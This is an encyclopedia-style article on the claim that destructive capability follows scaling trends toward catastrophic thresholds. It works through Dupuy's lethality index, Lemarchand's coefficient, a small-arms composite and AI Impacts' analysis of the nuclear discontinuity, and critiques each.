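# Scaling Laws for Destructive Technology: The Argument That Destructive Capability Grows Toward Catastrophic Thresholds, and Its Critics

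## The argument, its terms and its steps

Scaling laws for destructive technology are proposed patterns in how destructive capability changes over time. Destructive capability is the most harm that a weapon, a group or a civilisation could cause with the technology it has, and it is usually much greater than the harm people actually cause. Some physicists, security specialists and researchers on extraterrestrial intelligence hold that destructive capability has followed a measurable trend, growing faster than linearly, and that it has passed, or will pass, a level at which a war or an attack could destroy civilisation. Critics reply that the trend depends on what one chooses to measure, that it rests on few data points, or that destructive capability does not lead to actual destruction at any steady rate.

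In a December 2022 blog post, *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier argued that technology makes the short-term swings of history larger, that attack develops faster than defence, and that at some point a small group becomes able to destroy humanity. He added, "And if they can, sooner or later they will." Michael Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) presents the same idea as a graph, with a rising curve for the damage an individual or small group could do and a horizontal line for catastrophe. Nielsen thinks the curve is likely to reach the line, but he leaves the question open.

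### The four premises

The argument takes four steps:

1. A single number can express destructive capability across different weapons and periods.
2. That number follows a regular trend.
3. Some fixed level of it would make a catastrophe possible.
4. People who hold such a capability sooner or later use it.

The first three yield a date after which a catastrophe could happen. Only with the fourth does the argument yield the catastrophe itself.

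In *Búsqueda de señales de actividad tecnológica en la galaxia*, Lemarchand (2010), who directed an Argentine search for extraterrestrial signals, combined all four to estimate how long technological civilisations last. He measured weapons by a lethality coefficient, the largest number of victims a weapon could cause in an hour. He found that it had grown exponentially and concluded that humanity has had the means to annihilate itself since the end of the Second World War. He used the statistics of violence for the step from capability to use. Deaths in wars and terrorist attacks follow a regular distribution in which larger events are rarer, and by extending it he found that an event killing everyone was possible within the next few centuries. This extends the distribution far beyond the data, since the world's population is roughly a hundred times the death toll of the deadliest war in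 the record.

Measurement is hard even for the simplest weapons. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, collected data on more than 120 infantry weapons, from medieval bows to modern assault rifles. Projectile energy, an obvious measure, rose and fell over the centuries without a regular pattern. Range and rate of fire were no better on their own. The US Army researchers then multiplied projectile speed, effective range, projectile mass and rate of fire together, each raised to its own exponent, and fitted the exponents and the growth curve at the same time. The resulting composite rose smoothly over about 800 years.

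Kott and colleagues, however, picked the exponents to make the curve smooth, so its smoothness is weak evidence that small arms follow a law. Curves fitted only to data available in 1800 or 1900 offer a partial check, missing the later weapons by about 11 per cent on average. Kott and colleagues call the composite a "figure of regularity" and leave open whether it measures performance at all. The shape of the growth is also uncertain, since a plain exponential accounted for 94.2 per cent of the variation and the accelerating curve they preferred for 95.5 per cent. They set the exponential aside because it gave rate of fire almost no weight, which they judged implausible.

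A measure of destructive capability could describe one weapon, everything the world's armies own, or whatever a handful of people could obtain, and these can move in different directions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and a peak in the 1980s. Such a total can fall even while the knowledge behind the weapons remains.

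A threshold must be expressed in the same units as the trend. A weapon's score in victims per hour against ideal targets does not directly show whether a civilisation would survive, because survival also depends on how many weapons there are, where people live and how they protect themselves. If any of these change, the threshold moves as well as the trend. Proposed thresholds range from counts of warheads to the reach of a single attacker.

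MacAskill and Moorhouse treat growth in destructive power and growth in the chance of its use as two separate sources of risk. The distinction matters for the claim that a capability, once possessed, will be used sooner or later. If the chance of use stays at one per cent a year, the cumulative chance reaches 63 per cent after a century and then approaches 100 per cent. But if the yearly chance starts at one per cent and halves every ten years, as treaties, safeguards and habits of restraint build up, the chance that anyone ever uses the capability is about 14 per cent. Eventual use therefore follows from possession only if the yearly risk does not fall fast enough. How fast it falls depends on politics and institutions, and cannot be determined from trends in weapon performance.

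### Growth, power laws and two meanings of "superlinear"

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, and in superexponential growth that percentage rises. In a power law, one quantity is proportional to a fixed power of another. When a quantity grows as a power of time, its percentage growth rate falls over the years. Each type of growth starts at 1 in the table.

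| Period | Linear (add 1) | Power law (square of period + 1) | Exponential (double) | Superexponential (×2, ×3, ×4 …) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 25 | 16 | 120 |
| 5 | 6 | 36 | 32 | 720 |
| 6 | 7 | 49 | 64 | 5,040 |

The power law is larger than the exponential until the fifth period and smaller from the sixth. Anyone who saw only the first few rows would have trouble telling which curve would end up higher.

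Mixing up these forms leads to odd figures. Lemarchand reports that his lethality coefficient rose by a factor of 60 million in a hundred years, "or 600,000 per year". Dividing by a hundred treats exponential growth as linear. At a constant percentage rate, the same rise is about 20 per cent a year, which doubles the coefficient in just under four years.

"Superlinear" has two meanings in this debate. A quantity is superlinear over time if it grows faster than a straight line, as the last three columns of the table do. It is superlinear in an input if doubling the input more than doubles the output. The second meaning comes from the study of scaling. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) gives a standard formula, Y = Y₀Nᵝ. In the paper, N is a city's population, Y is something the city has or produces, Y₀ is a constant and β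 is the exponent. Scaling is superlinear if β is above 1, linear if it is 1 and sublinear if it is below 1. New patents in American cities had an exponent of 1.27, so a city twice as large produced about 2.4 times as many. Road surface in German cities had an exponent of 0.83, so a city twice as large had about 1.8 times as much.

Growth can be superlinear over time without being superlinear in the input, and vice versa. If an output grows as the square root of its input, and the input quadruples every decade (1, 4, 16, 64), the output doubles every decade (1, 2, 4, 8). That growth is exponential, and therefore superlinear, over time, but it is sublinear in the input because each fourfold increase in the input only doubles the output. If an output instead grows as the square of its input, and the input grows as the square root of time, the output grows linearly over time. Evidence that weapons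 have improved faster and faster therefore does not show that each additional unit of energy, money or effort produces more destruction than the last, nor does evidence of diminishing returns show that the trend over time must flatten.

The two senses connect when the output feeds back into its own growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) works through the mathematics for AI systems that help to build better AI systems, but the equations hold for any quantity A whose rate of increase depends on its present size. In the simplest version, that rate is kAʳ, where k is a constant. Growth is linear when r is 0 and exponential when r is 1. When r is above 1, A would reach infinity at a finite date. Bettencourt and colleagues derive the same behaviour for cities whose resources scale superlinearly with population, and add that real resources run out before that happens.

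Ord shows that superexponential growth need not reach infinity in finite time. If A increases at a rate equal to A multiplied by its own logarithm, it grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at every point in time. Growth can also have a ceiling. An exponential with a small braking term looks like a pure exponential at first and then levels off, so early data may fit both curves equally well.

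For the same reason, a "scaling law" is less certain than the word "law" suggests. In AI research, the phrase refers to the steady improvement of models as developers train them with more computing power, a pattern that has held while model size grew about a millionfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) nonetheless calls such laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees", which may fail beyond the observed range. They also predict technical scores, not the value users get from a model. Both limits apply to weapon trends too, which are based on far fewer observations.

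### When a growing quantity reaches a threshold

Suppose a unitless quantity starts at 1 and doubles every ten years, and the threshold is 1,000. Ten doublings multiply the quantity by 1,024, so it crosses the threshold after about 100 years. In general, the number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the threshold to the starting value, and the waiting time is that number multiplied by the doubling time.

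The time needed to reach the threshold is proportional to the doubling time. It is about 80 years if the quantity doubles every eight years, and about 150 if it doubles every fifteen. An error in the threshold matters less. With a doubling every ten years, a threshold of 10,000 instead of 1,000 delays the crossing by only 33 years. This helps defenders of the argument somewhat, since nobody knows the threshold well, but it holds only if growth stays exponential. If the quantity gained only 1 unit every ten years, it would need almost 10,000 years to reach 1,000, and if it levelled off at 800 it would never get there.

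Acceleration brings the crossing forward. If the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the quantity crosses the threshold after about 65 years. The quantity would become infinite in year 100 under this formula, so something must break the pattern before then. The formula does not determine what would break it, or whether the break would come before or after the threshold. For weapons, doubling times estimated from past data have a large forecast error.

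### Von Neumann's early statement

The argument is older than the nuclear bomb. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), a sceptical history of such predictions, traces it to the years after the First World War, when many writers and politicians reasoned that ever more powerful weapons would end civilisation. In a British parliamentary debate in 1932, the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin predicted that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. That war brought the bombing of cities and the atomic bomb, and civilisation survived it. Baldwin was right that weapons were becoming more destructive, but he underestimated how much destruction civilisation could survive. His error is a reason for caution about later forecasts like his, but it doesn't refute them, because the weapons have changed.

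John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the American nuclear programme and was then a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave the idea a more general form. His essay for *Fortune* magazine, *Can we survive technology?* (von Neumann, 1955), described a crisis built into the relation between technology and geography. The industrial revolution had made energy cheaper, control easier and communication faster. Because human reaction times and habits stay fixed, people used the extra speed to operate over larger areas in the same time, rather than to do the same things in less time. For two centuries there was always more room to expand into, but the Earth does not grow, and von Neumann thought that the reach of technology had come close to covering all of it.

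The first signs he saw were military. By 1940 even the larger countries of western Europe were too small to absorb a major defeat, and he expected existing nations soon to be as vulnerable as Manhattan Island would have been to the weapons of 1900. He considered nuclear weapons the climax of this development rather than its cause. He expected deliberate control of the climate to come next, within a few decades, and its effects to cross any border.

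Von Neumann rejected a ban on the dangerous technologies. He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and that attempts to keep military science secret worked for perhaps five years. A ban would have to cover the whole world, and nations able to create an authority strong enough to enforce it would already have solved their political problem. He also thought that industrial society would refuse. He found abolishing war more appealing, but doubted that fear would be enough to achieve it, because the revulsion against war after 1918 had not lasted twenty years. He wrote of the new powers that "once such possibilities become actual, they will be exploited". The only safeguard he saw was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He declined to offer a complete recipe and said only that people would need patience, flexibility and intelligence.

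The essay contains no data series, growth rate or unit of destructive capability. Its case rests on a fixed limit and a judgement about human conduct, and Nielsen is right to read it as an argument about technology in general. Some of its specific forecasts have held up better than others. Von Neumann suggested that energy might be as free as air within a few decades, which has not happened, but he also warned that most first guesses about such changes turn out wrong.

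Later writers have tried to quantify the argument or to show that the data support a different conclusion. Some score weapons with lethality indices, which estimate how many people a weapon could incapacitate under ideal conditions, and hold that lethality has risen over the long run. Others hold that the largest jumps came from new physics, which no earlier trend would have predicted. A third group argues that damage grows more slowly than the energy of an explosion, so energy figures exaggerate the growth in destructive capability. A fourth holds that the danger lies less in the arsenals of states than in what small groups can do.

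## The case that weapon lethality follows a long-run trend

Showing that destructive capability follows a trend requires a scale that covers both swords and hydrogen bombs. The best-known scale comes from *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study for the US Army by the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, a group of military historians under Trevor Dupuy, a retired colonel. The Army wanted to learn how armies had adjusted their tactics to deadlier weapons in the past. To compare those weapons, Dupuy worked out a Theoretical Lethality Index in an annex for 28 of them, from the hand weapons of antiquity to nuclear bombs.

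### The Theoretical Lethality Index

The Army had defined lethality as a weapon's inherent capability to kill people or make equipment ineffective in a given period. Dupuy turned this into a product of six factors:

- rate of fire, the number of effective strikes in an hour under ideal conditions
- targets per strike, the number of people one strike could hit in a dense formation
- relative effect, the share of hits that put the victim out of action
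- range, which enters as 1 plus the square root of the effective range in thousands of yards
- accuracy, the chance that an aimed strike hits
- reliability, which allows for misfires and duds

Dupuy estimated that a swordsman can strike about 100 times an hour and disables an opponent with one blow in five. All the other factors are 1, so a sword scores 100 × 0.2 = 20. The US Army's 1903 Springfield rifle scores 600 × 1 × 0.8 × 1.894 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 778. For tanks and aircraft, he added up the scores of the weapons on board, multiplied the sum by the square root of the machine's speed in miles per hour, and added a bonus for its ability to survive hits. For nuclear weapons, he counted only the area of blast damage and ignored heat, radiation and the means of delivery.

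| Weapon | Index | Multiple of a hand weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Sword, pike and other hand weapons | 20 | 1 |
| Longbow | 34 | 1.7 |
| Arquebus (early handgun) | 10 | 0.5 |
| 17th-century musket | 19 | 1 |
| 18th-century flintlock musket | 47 | 2.4 |
| Mid-19th-century rifle | 154 | 7.7 |
| Springfield rifle, 1903 | 778 | 39 |
| 18th-century 12-pounder cannon | 3,970 | 200 |
| First World War machine gun | 12,730 | 640 |
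| French 75 mm field gun | 340,000 | 17,000 |
| V-2 ballistic missile | 861,000 | 43,000 |
| Second World War fighter-bomber | 3,037,900 | 150,000 |
| 20-kiloton nuclear airburst | 48,550,000 | 2.4 million |
| One-megaton nuclear airburst | 661,500,000 | 33 million |

Three of the factors cannot exceed 1, and the square root keeps the range factor small. Even the V-2, with a range of about 200 miles, has a range factor of only 19. Almost all of the growth in lethality therefore comes from faster fire and from hitting more people at once. The First World War machine gun delivers 160 times as many strikes an hour as a swordsman, which explains most of the difference in lethality between the two weapons. Among weapons more lethal than the machine gun, most of the growth comes from explosions that cover more ground.

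The scores barely rose for some two thousand years. The arquebus, one of the first firearms, scores half as much as a sword, and the 17th-century musket had only just caught up. But the index supports an accelerating trend, and the clearest example is the field gun. A 12-pounder cannon of the 16th century scores 43. Its 17th-century successor scores 5 times as much, the 18th-century version 17 times as much as that, and the French 75 mm gun, which entered service in 1897, 86 times as much as the 18th-century version. Each step took roughly a century and multiplied the score by more than the one before.

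Nuclear weapons don't account for the whole rise. The lethality score of conventional weapons grew from 20 to about 3 million, a factor of 150,000, and the megaton bomb multiplied that by a further 218. Measured in powers of ten, which suit a quantity that grows by percentages, more than two-thirds of the rise came before the atomic bomb. The share falls to about 60 per cent without the bonus for speed, which favours aircraft. That earlier growth is probably the best reason to think that the long-run rise is more than a difference between the periods before and after 1945.

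The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization also drew up a list of 18 major advances in lethality, based on its historians' judgement rather than casualty figures. Eight fall in the two thousand years between the long Macedonian pike of about 359 BC and the flintlock musket with bayonet of about 1700. The other ten fall in roughly the century that ended with the atomic bomb. The list may be biased toward recent weapons, since historians know them better and may divide their development more finely, but it agrees with the index.

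In another of the study's annexes, the historian Theodore Ropp gave a reason to expect steadier progress in future. He explained that military innovation had been irregular because craftsmen guarded their secrets, inventors lost and rediscovered the same ideas, and long periods of peace separated the wars in which armies learned. Modern states had since brought business, science and military staffs together in permanent research institutions, which made continuous development possible. On this view, organised research produces a regular trend, which should appear mainly in the last hundred and fifty years. Dupuy's group nonetheless described its own graph of the index as a record of "major discontinuities".

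### What "theoretical" leaves out

The index leaves out terrain, weather, morale, training, leadership and ammunition supply. It assumes that every blow has a target and that nobody dodges, digs in or shoots back. The main report of the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization compares lethality in this sense to a mathematical limit, which soldiers can approach but never reach. The report distinguishes lethality from combat effectiveness, the chance of getting the result one wants in a battle. The tank of 1916, for instance, was lethal for its time, but its first users achieved little with it.

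Dupuy began comparing theoretical scores with real casualties, using eight Napoleonic battles and eight from the American Civil War. The Civil War rifle scores 154 on the index, more than triple the Napoleonic flintlock musket's 47, but casualties per weapon in an average battle rose by a factor of only 1.84. Artillery became less deadly, and a Napoleonic cannon caused 3.4 times as many casualties as a Civil War cannon. Dupuy argued that the rifle's longer range kept the armies further apart, so neither rifles nor cannon did as much harm as they could have. The comparison is rough because he had to assume, on what he called "rather scanty evidence", how many wounds in the Napoleonic battles came from blades, muskets and cannon. Still, it suggests that improving a weapon can increase battlefield casualties much less than its theoretical score implies.

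Dupuy readily admitted that some of the paper values depend on arbitrary choices. He picked the constant in the range formula "somewhat arbitrarily and intuitively", and he assumed that a cannonball would disable one man for every pound it weighed. His choice of target density matters most. For every weapon that hits an area, he assumed massed soldiers, each occupying four square feet of ground. This assumption puts 661.5 million people, about a fifth of everyone alive in 1964, inside the megaton bomb's circle of about 95 square miles.

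If each person instead had 400 square feet, roughly the density of Manhattan, shells and bombs would score a hundredth as much, while rifles and machine guns, which hit one person at a time, would keep their scores. The French 75 mm gun would fall from 340,000 to 3,400, below the machine gun. The megaton bomb would fall to 6.6 million, only about twice the score of a Second World War fighter-bomber, most of whose points come from its eight machine guns. That ratio greatly understates the difference in what the two could do to a city. Scores would still rise by a factor of 330,000 from the sword to the megaton bomb, so the trend would still be upward. But its steepness, and even the order of some weapons, depend on an assumption about infantry density that was out of date for most of the weapons on the list.

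Dupuy warned that his figures were only relative and that nobody should tie them to a period of time or an area of ground. Later readers have often taken them more literally. *On Lethality* (Hinck, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), for example, credits Dupuy with the first military theory of lethality and describes his index as the number of people a weapon could kill in an hour. The paper also reports the criticism that such measures look objective but rest on subjective ideas of what "lethal" means. It argues that the US military should count soldiers' ability to adapt and recover as part of lethality, and cites Vietnam as a war in which overwhelming firepower did not bring victory.

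That last point does little to weaken the trend view, which concerns how much harm people could do, not whether the harm would win a war. The charge of subjectivity is more serious, because someone who made different but equally reasonable choices about density, speed and range would get a different growth rate, and no outside standard can settle which rate is right.

### Lemarchand's lethality coefficient

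Lemarchand gives the steepest version of the trend. His lethality coefficient closely resembles Dupuy's index in its factors and early values. Lemarchand (2010), in *Ciencia para la paz y en beneficio de la humanidad*, a paper on ethical oaths for scientists, traces the coefficient over 25 centuries. The coefficient rose from about 10 in the time of the early Greek philosophers to about 50 at the start of the 19th century. It doubled in the 19th century and grew by a factor of 60 million in the 20th.

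The average growth rates that follow from these factors are easier to compare than the factors themselves:

| Period | Total rise | Average growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th century BC to early 19th century | 5 times | 0.07% | about 1,000 years |
| 19th century | 2 times | 0.7% | 100 years |
| 20th century | 60 million times | 20% | just under 4 years |

Lemarchand calculates that lethality grew 276 million times as fast in the 20th century as in the preceding 23 centuries, and 30 million times as fast as in the 19th. He got both numbers by dividing each total growth factor by the number of years, the same mistake that produced the figure of "600,000 per year" in his paper on extraterrestrial signals. In percentage terms, the 20th-century growth rate was about 280 times the rate for the long period before 1800 and about 28 times the 19th-century rate. This is still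 a large acceleration, if one accepts the factor of 60 million.

There are reasons to doubt Lemarchand's growth rate of 20 per cent a year. By his figures, the coefficient was about 100 in 1900, which is lower than Dupuy's score for a mid-19th-century rifle. The French 75 mm gun, which Dupuy scores at 340,000, was already in service by then. Dupuy's index rises by a factor of about 1,950 from that gun to the one-megaton bomb, which is 8 per cent a year over a century. Lemarchand wrote that he had plotted the most representative weapon of each period, which may explain the difference. If an infantry weapon represents 1900 and a hydrogen bomb represents 2000, the series mixes improvements in weapons with a change in the kind of weapon chosen.

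The rise also spans the change from conventional to nuclear weapons, and it was uneven over the century. The United States tested its first megaton-range device in 1952, and the largest bomb ever exploded dates from 1961. Most of the increase in a single weapon's destructive capability therefore came in the first six decades, and 20 per cent a year is an average of a steep climb and a plateau. Another series in Lemarchand's paper has fallen since the Cold War. The explosive power of the world's nuclear arsenals was equivalent to about 7,000 kilograms of TNT per person in the 1960s and 1970s, but disarmament and population growth had reduced it to about 1,200 kilograms by the time he wrote.

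The coefficient's highest values cannot be counts of real victims. Multiplying the 1900 value of 100 by 60 million gives 6 billion, roughly the world's population in 2000. Lemarchand concluded from his graph that existing weapons could exterminate humanity within hours. But he also cites simulations of a one-megaton explosion high above a large city, which estimate 4.2 million deaths in the first hours for New York, 2.8 million for London and 8.5 million for New Delhi. Dupuy's score for a bomb of that size is about 80 to 240 times higher. The simulated death tolls are still catastrophic, but they depend on where people live, which the coefficient doesn't account for.

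Lemarchand attributed the acceleration to the growing number of scientists who entered the war ministries from 1939 and stayed after the war. By one estimate from the 1980s, a fifth of the world's scientists worked directly or indirectly on military research. If research effort drives lethality, lethality should have grown faster in the century when that effort multiplied than in earlier centuries, which fits Ropp's expectation. The growth would then last only as long as governments kept funding the research and there was more physics to discover. The series omits chemical and biological weapons because Lemarchand had no reliable values for them.

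### Eight centuries of small arms

The small-arms study by Kott and colleagues avoids the jump from conventional to nuclear weapons because it compares only weapons that one foot soldier can carry and operate. It also leaves out pistols and submachine guns. They otherwise used every weapon they had data for, mostly from western Europe and the United States, and estimated some of the introduction dates.

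The individual properties changed a great deal over the period, but they did not all improve together. An English longbow of about 1180 shot a 102-gram arrow at 47 metres a second, with an effective range of 75 metres and a rate of five shots a minute. An American assault rifle of 2008 fires a 4-gram bullet at 900 metres a second, with an effective range of 550 metres and a rate of up to 700 rounds a minute. The hand cannon of about 1350, for example, fired a faster projectile than the longbow, but it could fire only once every two minutes and had an effective range of only 25 metres.

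The method goes back to a 1973 study of jet engines by Arthur Alexander and J. R. Nelson, who found that a weighted sum of the logarithms of an engine's properties tracked the date of its introduction. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the properties, each raised to a power, so the composite for small arms has the form

F = k × V² × Dᵃ × Mᵇ × Rᶜ

where V is projectile speed, D effective range, M projectile mass and R rate of fire. Kott and colleagues fixed the exponent of speed at 2 so that part of the formula would correspond to the projectile's energy. The data then determined the other three exponents, relative to that one. Alexander and Nelson had assumed exponential growth. Kott and colleagues tried five growth models, and each gave a different set of exponents.

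| Growth model | How the percentage growth rate behaves | Exponent of range | Exponent of mass | Exponent of rate of fire | R² | BIC | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | stays constant | 1.81 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.942 | −303 | 13.3% |
| Quadratic | rises in a straight line | 2.35 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.955 | −326 | 11.2% |
| Cubic | rises with the square of time | 2.70 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.950 | −315 | 17.9% |
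| Double exponential | rises exponentially | 2.20 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.955 | −318 | 11.4% |
| Piecewise | constant, with one change in 1832 | 1.64 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.961 | −334 | 15.3% |

R² is the share of the variation that a model accounts for. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) falls as the fit improves and rises with each adjustable number in the model, and a lower value is better. The forecast error is the average from three tests on later weapons. Kott and colleagues fitted each model to the weapons known in 1800 and used that fit to predict those of 1800 to 1900 and those of 1800 to 2015. They also fitted each model to the weapons known in 1900 to predict those of 1900 to 2015.

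Kott and colleagues rejected the exponential model because it gave rate of fire an implausibly small weight, and they chose the quadratic one. The piecewise model has a better R² and BIC, but they judged the quadratic model best overall after also considering simplicity and the forecast tests, where it had the smallest error. Those tests put the piecewise model at a disadvantage. Its two halves meet in 1832, a date taken from a historian's earlier work on the pace of technology, and nobody in 1800 could have estimated the second half from the weapons of the time.

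The choice between the two models matters for the argument about trends because only the quadratic model describes a single pattern from the longbow to the assault rifle. The piecewise model has two periods with different rates of growth, and someone who knew only the first could not have foreseen the second. The piecewise model seems to describe the past better, but the quadratic model seems to forecast better, so 800 years of data have arguably not settled which to use.

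In the quadratic model, the composite grows by about 0.4 per cent a year in 1300, 1.9 per cent in 1700 and 3 per cent in 2000, so its doubling time shrinks from about 180 years to 23. Kott and colleagues believe this is the longest exponential or superexponential trend reported for any technology. They mention a possible mechanism, proposed by R. C. Seamans in 1969, in which competitors keep responding to each other's improvements and so produce steady percentage growth. The recent rate is far below Lemarchand's 20 per cent, which suggests that infantry weapons and the most destructive weapons of an age have different growth rates, even if both have accelerated. The formula reaches its lowest point in 1200 and gives higher values for earlier dates, so it cannot describe the centuries before the longbow.

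### How much of the regularity is built in

The main objection to this result is that Kott and colleagues chose the exponents to make the composite rise smoothly. Speed, range and rate of fire were all far higher in 2000 than in 1200, so many combinations of them would have risen over the period. The high R² is partly a result of choosing the combination that rose most evenly.

The procedure also makes the five models hard to compare. Each has its own exponents, so each describes the history of a slightly different quantity. Rate of fire has almost no weight in the exponential model's composite but considerable weight in the cubic model's. Small differences in R² between the models are therefore weak evidence of which growth pattern is correct.

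Kott and colleagues do not answer the objection directly, but parts of their paper can serve as a reply. They leave open whether the composite measures performance, and they warn that a higher value does not make a weapon better. They also checked the exponents against what specialists would expect. For instance, the large exponent for range fits the long effort by armies to fight from further away and so lose fewer of their own soldiers. This check helps a little, although an exponent is easy to explain once one has seen it.

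The tests on held-back centuries are the better answer. The later weapons had no influence on the exponents in those tests, so the composite's predictions could have been badly wrong after 1800 or 1900, but they were not. The result is weakened because Kott and colleagues also used the tests to help choose among the models, so the winning model's score is no longer an independent check on it. The periods also overlap, so the three tests provide less evidence than three independent tests would.

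The paper's average forecast error of 11 per cent makes sense for the logarithm of the composite, but hardly for the composite itself. The eight weapons that the paper prints as examples lie above or below the final curve by factors of about 1.5 to 3.5, even though they helped to determine it. The logarithm is about 6 for a modern rifle, so an 11 per cent error in it means that the forecast is off by a factor of between four and five. The final curve rises about 12-fold from 1800 to 1900, 28-fold from 1900 to 2015 and 330-fold over both periods, so an error of that size is modest for the longest forecast but considerable for the two shorter ones.

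Every weapon in the data from after about 1991 also falls below the curve, because the quadratic model reaches 6.18, the highest logarithm in the data, around that year. This could be ordinary scatter, since the gap is no larger than some of the earlier ones. It could also be the beginning of a plateau, which a quadratic curve cannot represent. Distinguishing scatter from a plateau would take some decades of further data. A quicker test would be to apply the published exponents, unchanged, to historical small arms from outside Europe and North America, since those weapons contributed little or nothing to those exponents.

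For now, Dupuy's index is the best independent check, despite its faults, because he set its factors one by one without fitting them to a curve over time. His scores for infantry weapons have much the same shape as the composite. They fall when the first firearms replace bows, recover slowly, and then climb faster and faster from the 18th century to the early 20th. The acceleration appears under two very different methods, which is stronger support for the trend view than the smoothness of either series. Its size, however, depends on the method. An 18th-century musket scores 1.4 times as much as a longbow in Dupuy's index, but about 38 times as much by the formula of Kott and colleagues. Between about 1700 and 1903, Dupuy's infantry scores rise 17-fold, while the curve of Kott and colleagues rises about 100-fold.

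## The case that the great jumps come from new physics, not from a trend

Dupuy's lethality index and the small-arms composite both rise at an accelerating rate, and forecasters who trust them expect the rise to continue. Other researchers think the largest single increase in destructive capability came from new physics instead of a trend. Explosives were improving very slowly when physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the size of the jump seven years later depended on a fact about atoms that was not in any record of earlier weapons. On this view, destructive capability increases in rare steps, and the trend among weapons between two steps gives little indication of how large the next step will be.

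### Seven thousand years of progress at once

The main evidence comes from *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* by AI Impacts, a research group that collects cases of abrupt technological progress, mainly to judge how abruptly AI might advance. The paper compares explosives by their relative effectiveness factor, which is the mass of TNT equivalent to one unit mass of the explosive. Gunpowder, the earliest known explosive, has a factor of about 0.5. Hexanitrobenzene, the strongest chemical explosive before the atomic bomb, has a factor of 1.85. The Nagasaki bomb had a factor of about 4,500, so a weapon weighing about 4.4 tons released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT.

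AI Impacts measures such a jump by the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce it. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the old rate of progress as the average between the first and last points of the earlier trend, so the calculation needs only three explosives. From 800 to 1942 the best factor rose 3.7 times, which is 1.9 doublings in 1,142 years, or one doubling every 605 years. From hexanitrobenzene in 1942 to the Nagasaki bomb it rose about 2,430 times, or 11.2 doublings. At the old rate, that rise would have taken until around the year 8750, or about 6,800 years, which AI Impacts rounds to seven thousand.

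Other assumptions about the old rate give other answers:

| Assumed progress before the bomb | Doubling time | Years of progress in the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, from gunpowder to 1942 | 605 years | about 6,800 |
| Exponential, at the rate of the last century before the bomb | 380 years | about 4,300 |
| Exponential, leaving out gunpowder | about 270 years or more | over 3,000 |
| Straight line, from gunpowder to 1942 | none | about 3.8 million |

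The second row uses an estimate from Korzekwa's *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) that the energy per kilogram of conventional explosives rose by 20 per cent in the hundred years before 1945. The third row uses AI Impacts' own alternative trend, which starts later and is steeper.

The figure of 7,000 years is approximate, and it is large partly because earlier progress was so slow. But the bomb would be an exceptional jump at any plausible rate of earlier progress. For the jump to equal only a century of progress, explosives would have had to improve by about 8 per cent a year. AI Impacts left out many explosives between gunpowder and 1942, but it checked that none was stronger than hexanitrobenzene, so the omissions do not change the end points of the trend. It also counted the weight of the whole nuclear weapon but only the explosive material of the conventional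 ones, which makes the jump look slightly smaller than it was.

### The same bomb in dollars

Some theories of steady progress predict smooth improvement much more firmly for cost than for energy per kilogram, so AI Impacts also estimated the cost of explosive energy. The marginal cost in the table is the cost of making one more bomb. The average cost also includes the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that developed the first atomic bombs.

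| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent (2014 dollars) | How AI Impacts reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 | price per pound, adjusted for its lower energy |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 | 44 cents a pound, adjusted for inflation |
| First nuclear bombs, marginal | $16,800 | $335 million for a 20-kiloton bomb |
| First nuclear bombs, average | $111,000 | $20 billion spread over nine such bombs |
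| Later programme of 3,000 weapons | $400 | $60 billion, at 50 kilotons each |

The first bombs were no advance over TNT in energy per dollar. At $335 million for 4.4 tons, the bomb cost about 7,200 times as much per ton as TNT but released only 4,500 times as much energy per ton, so each unit of energy cost about 1.6 times as much. The bomb was still a huge advance for an air force limited by how much one aircraft could carry rather than by its budget.

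AI Impacts warns that the cost data are weak. The price behind the marginal figure, $25 million at the time, comes from an anecdote about a conversation just before the Nagasaki flight. The conventional prices cover only the explosive material, while the nuclear ones cover finished weapons, so conventional bombs may have cost much more than the table shows. AI Impacts dates the TNT price to 1920, but the document it cites is a hearing on a 1918 spending bill, and wartime demand may have raised the price. Some of the 3,000 weapons in the later programme may be refurbished old ones. The programme's 50-kiloton bomb also replaces one of up to 360 kilotons, so its designers were not trying to get the most energy for the money. At 360 kilotons, the same price per weapon would be about $56 per ton. Without a longer series of prices, AI Impacts could not calculate a discontinuity in cost, and it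 concluded only that a surprising fall in cost was unlikely.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano compared nuclear weapons with conventional firebombing by cost per death in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He put the cost of firebombing at roughly $10,000 per death, though he was unsure of this figure, and assumed that each nuclear weapon would kill about 100,000 people. By these figures, the wartime atomic bombs cost about as much per death as firebombing, even including the whole Manhattan Project. By 1950, when the United States had more than 100 bombs, they cost about a tenth as much per death. He estimated that nuclear weapons took about four years to develop and another four to substantially overtake conventional explosives.

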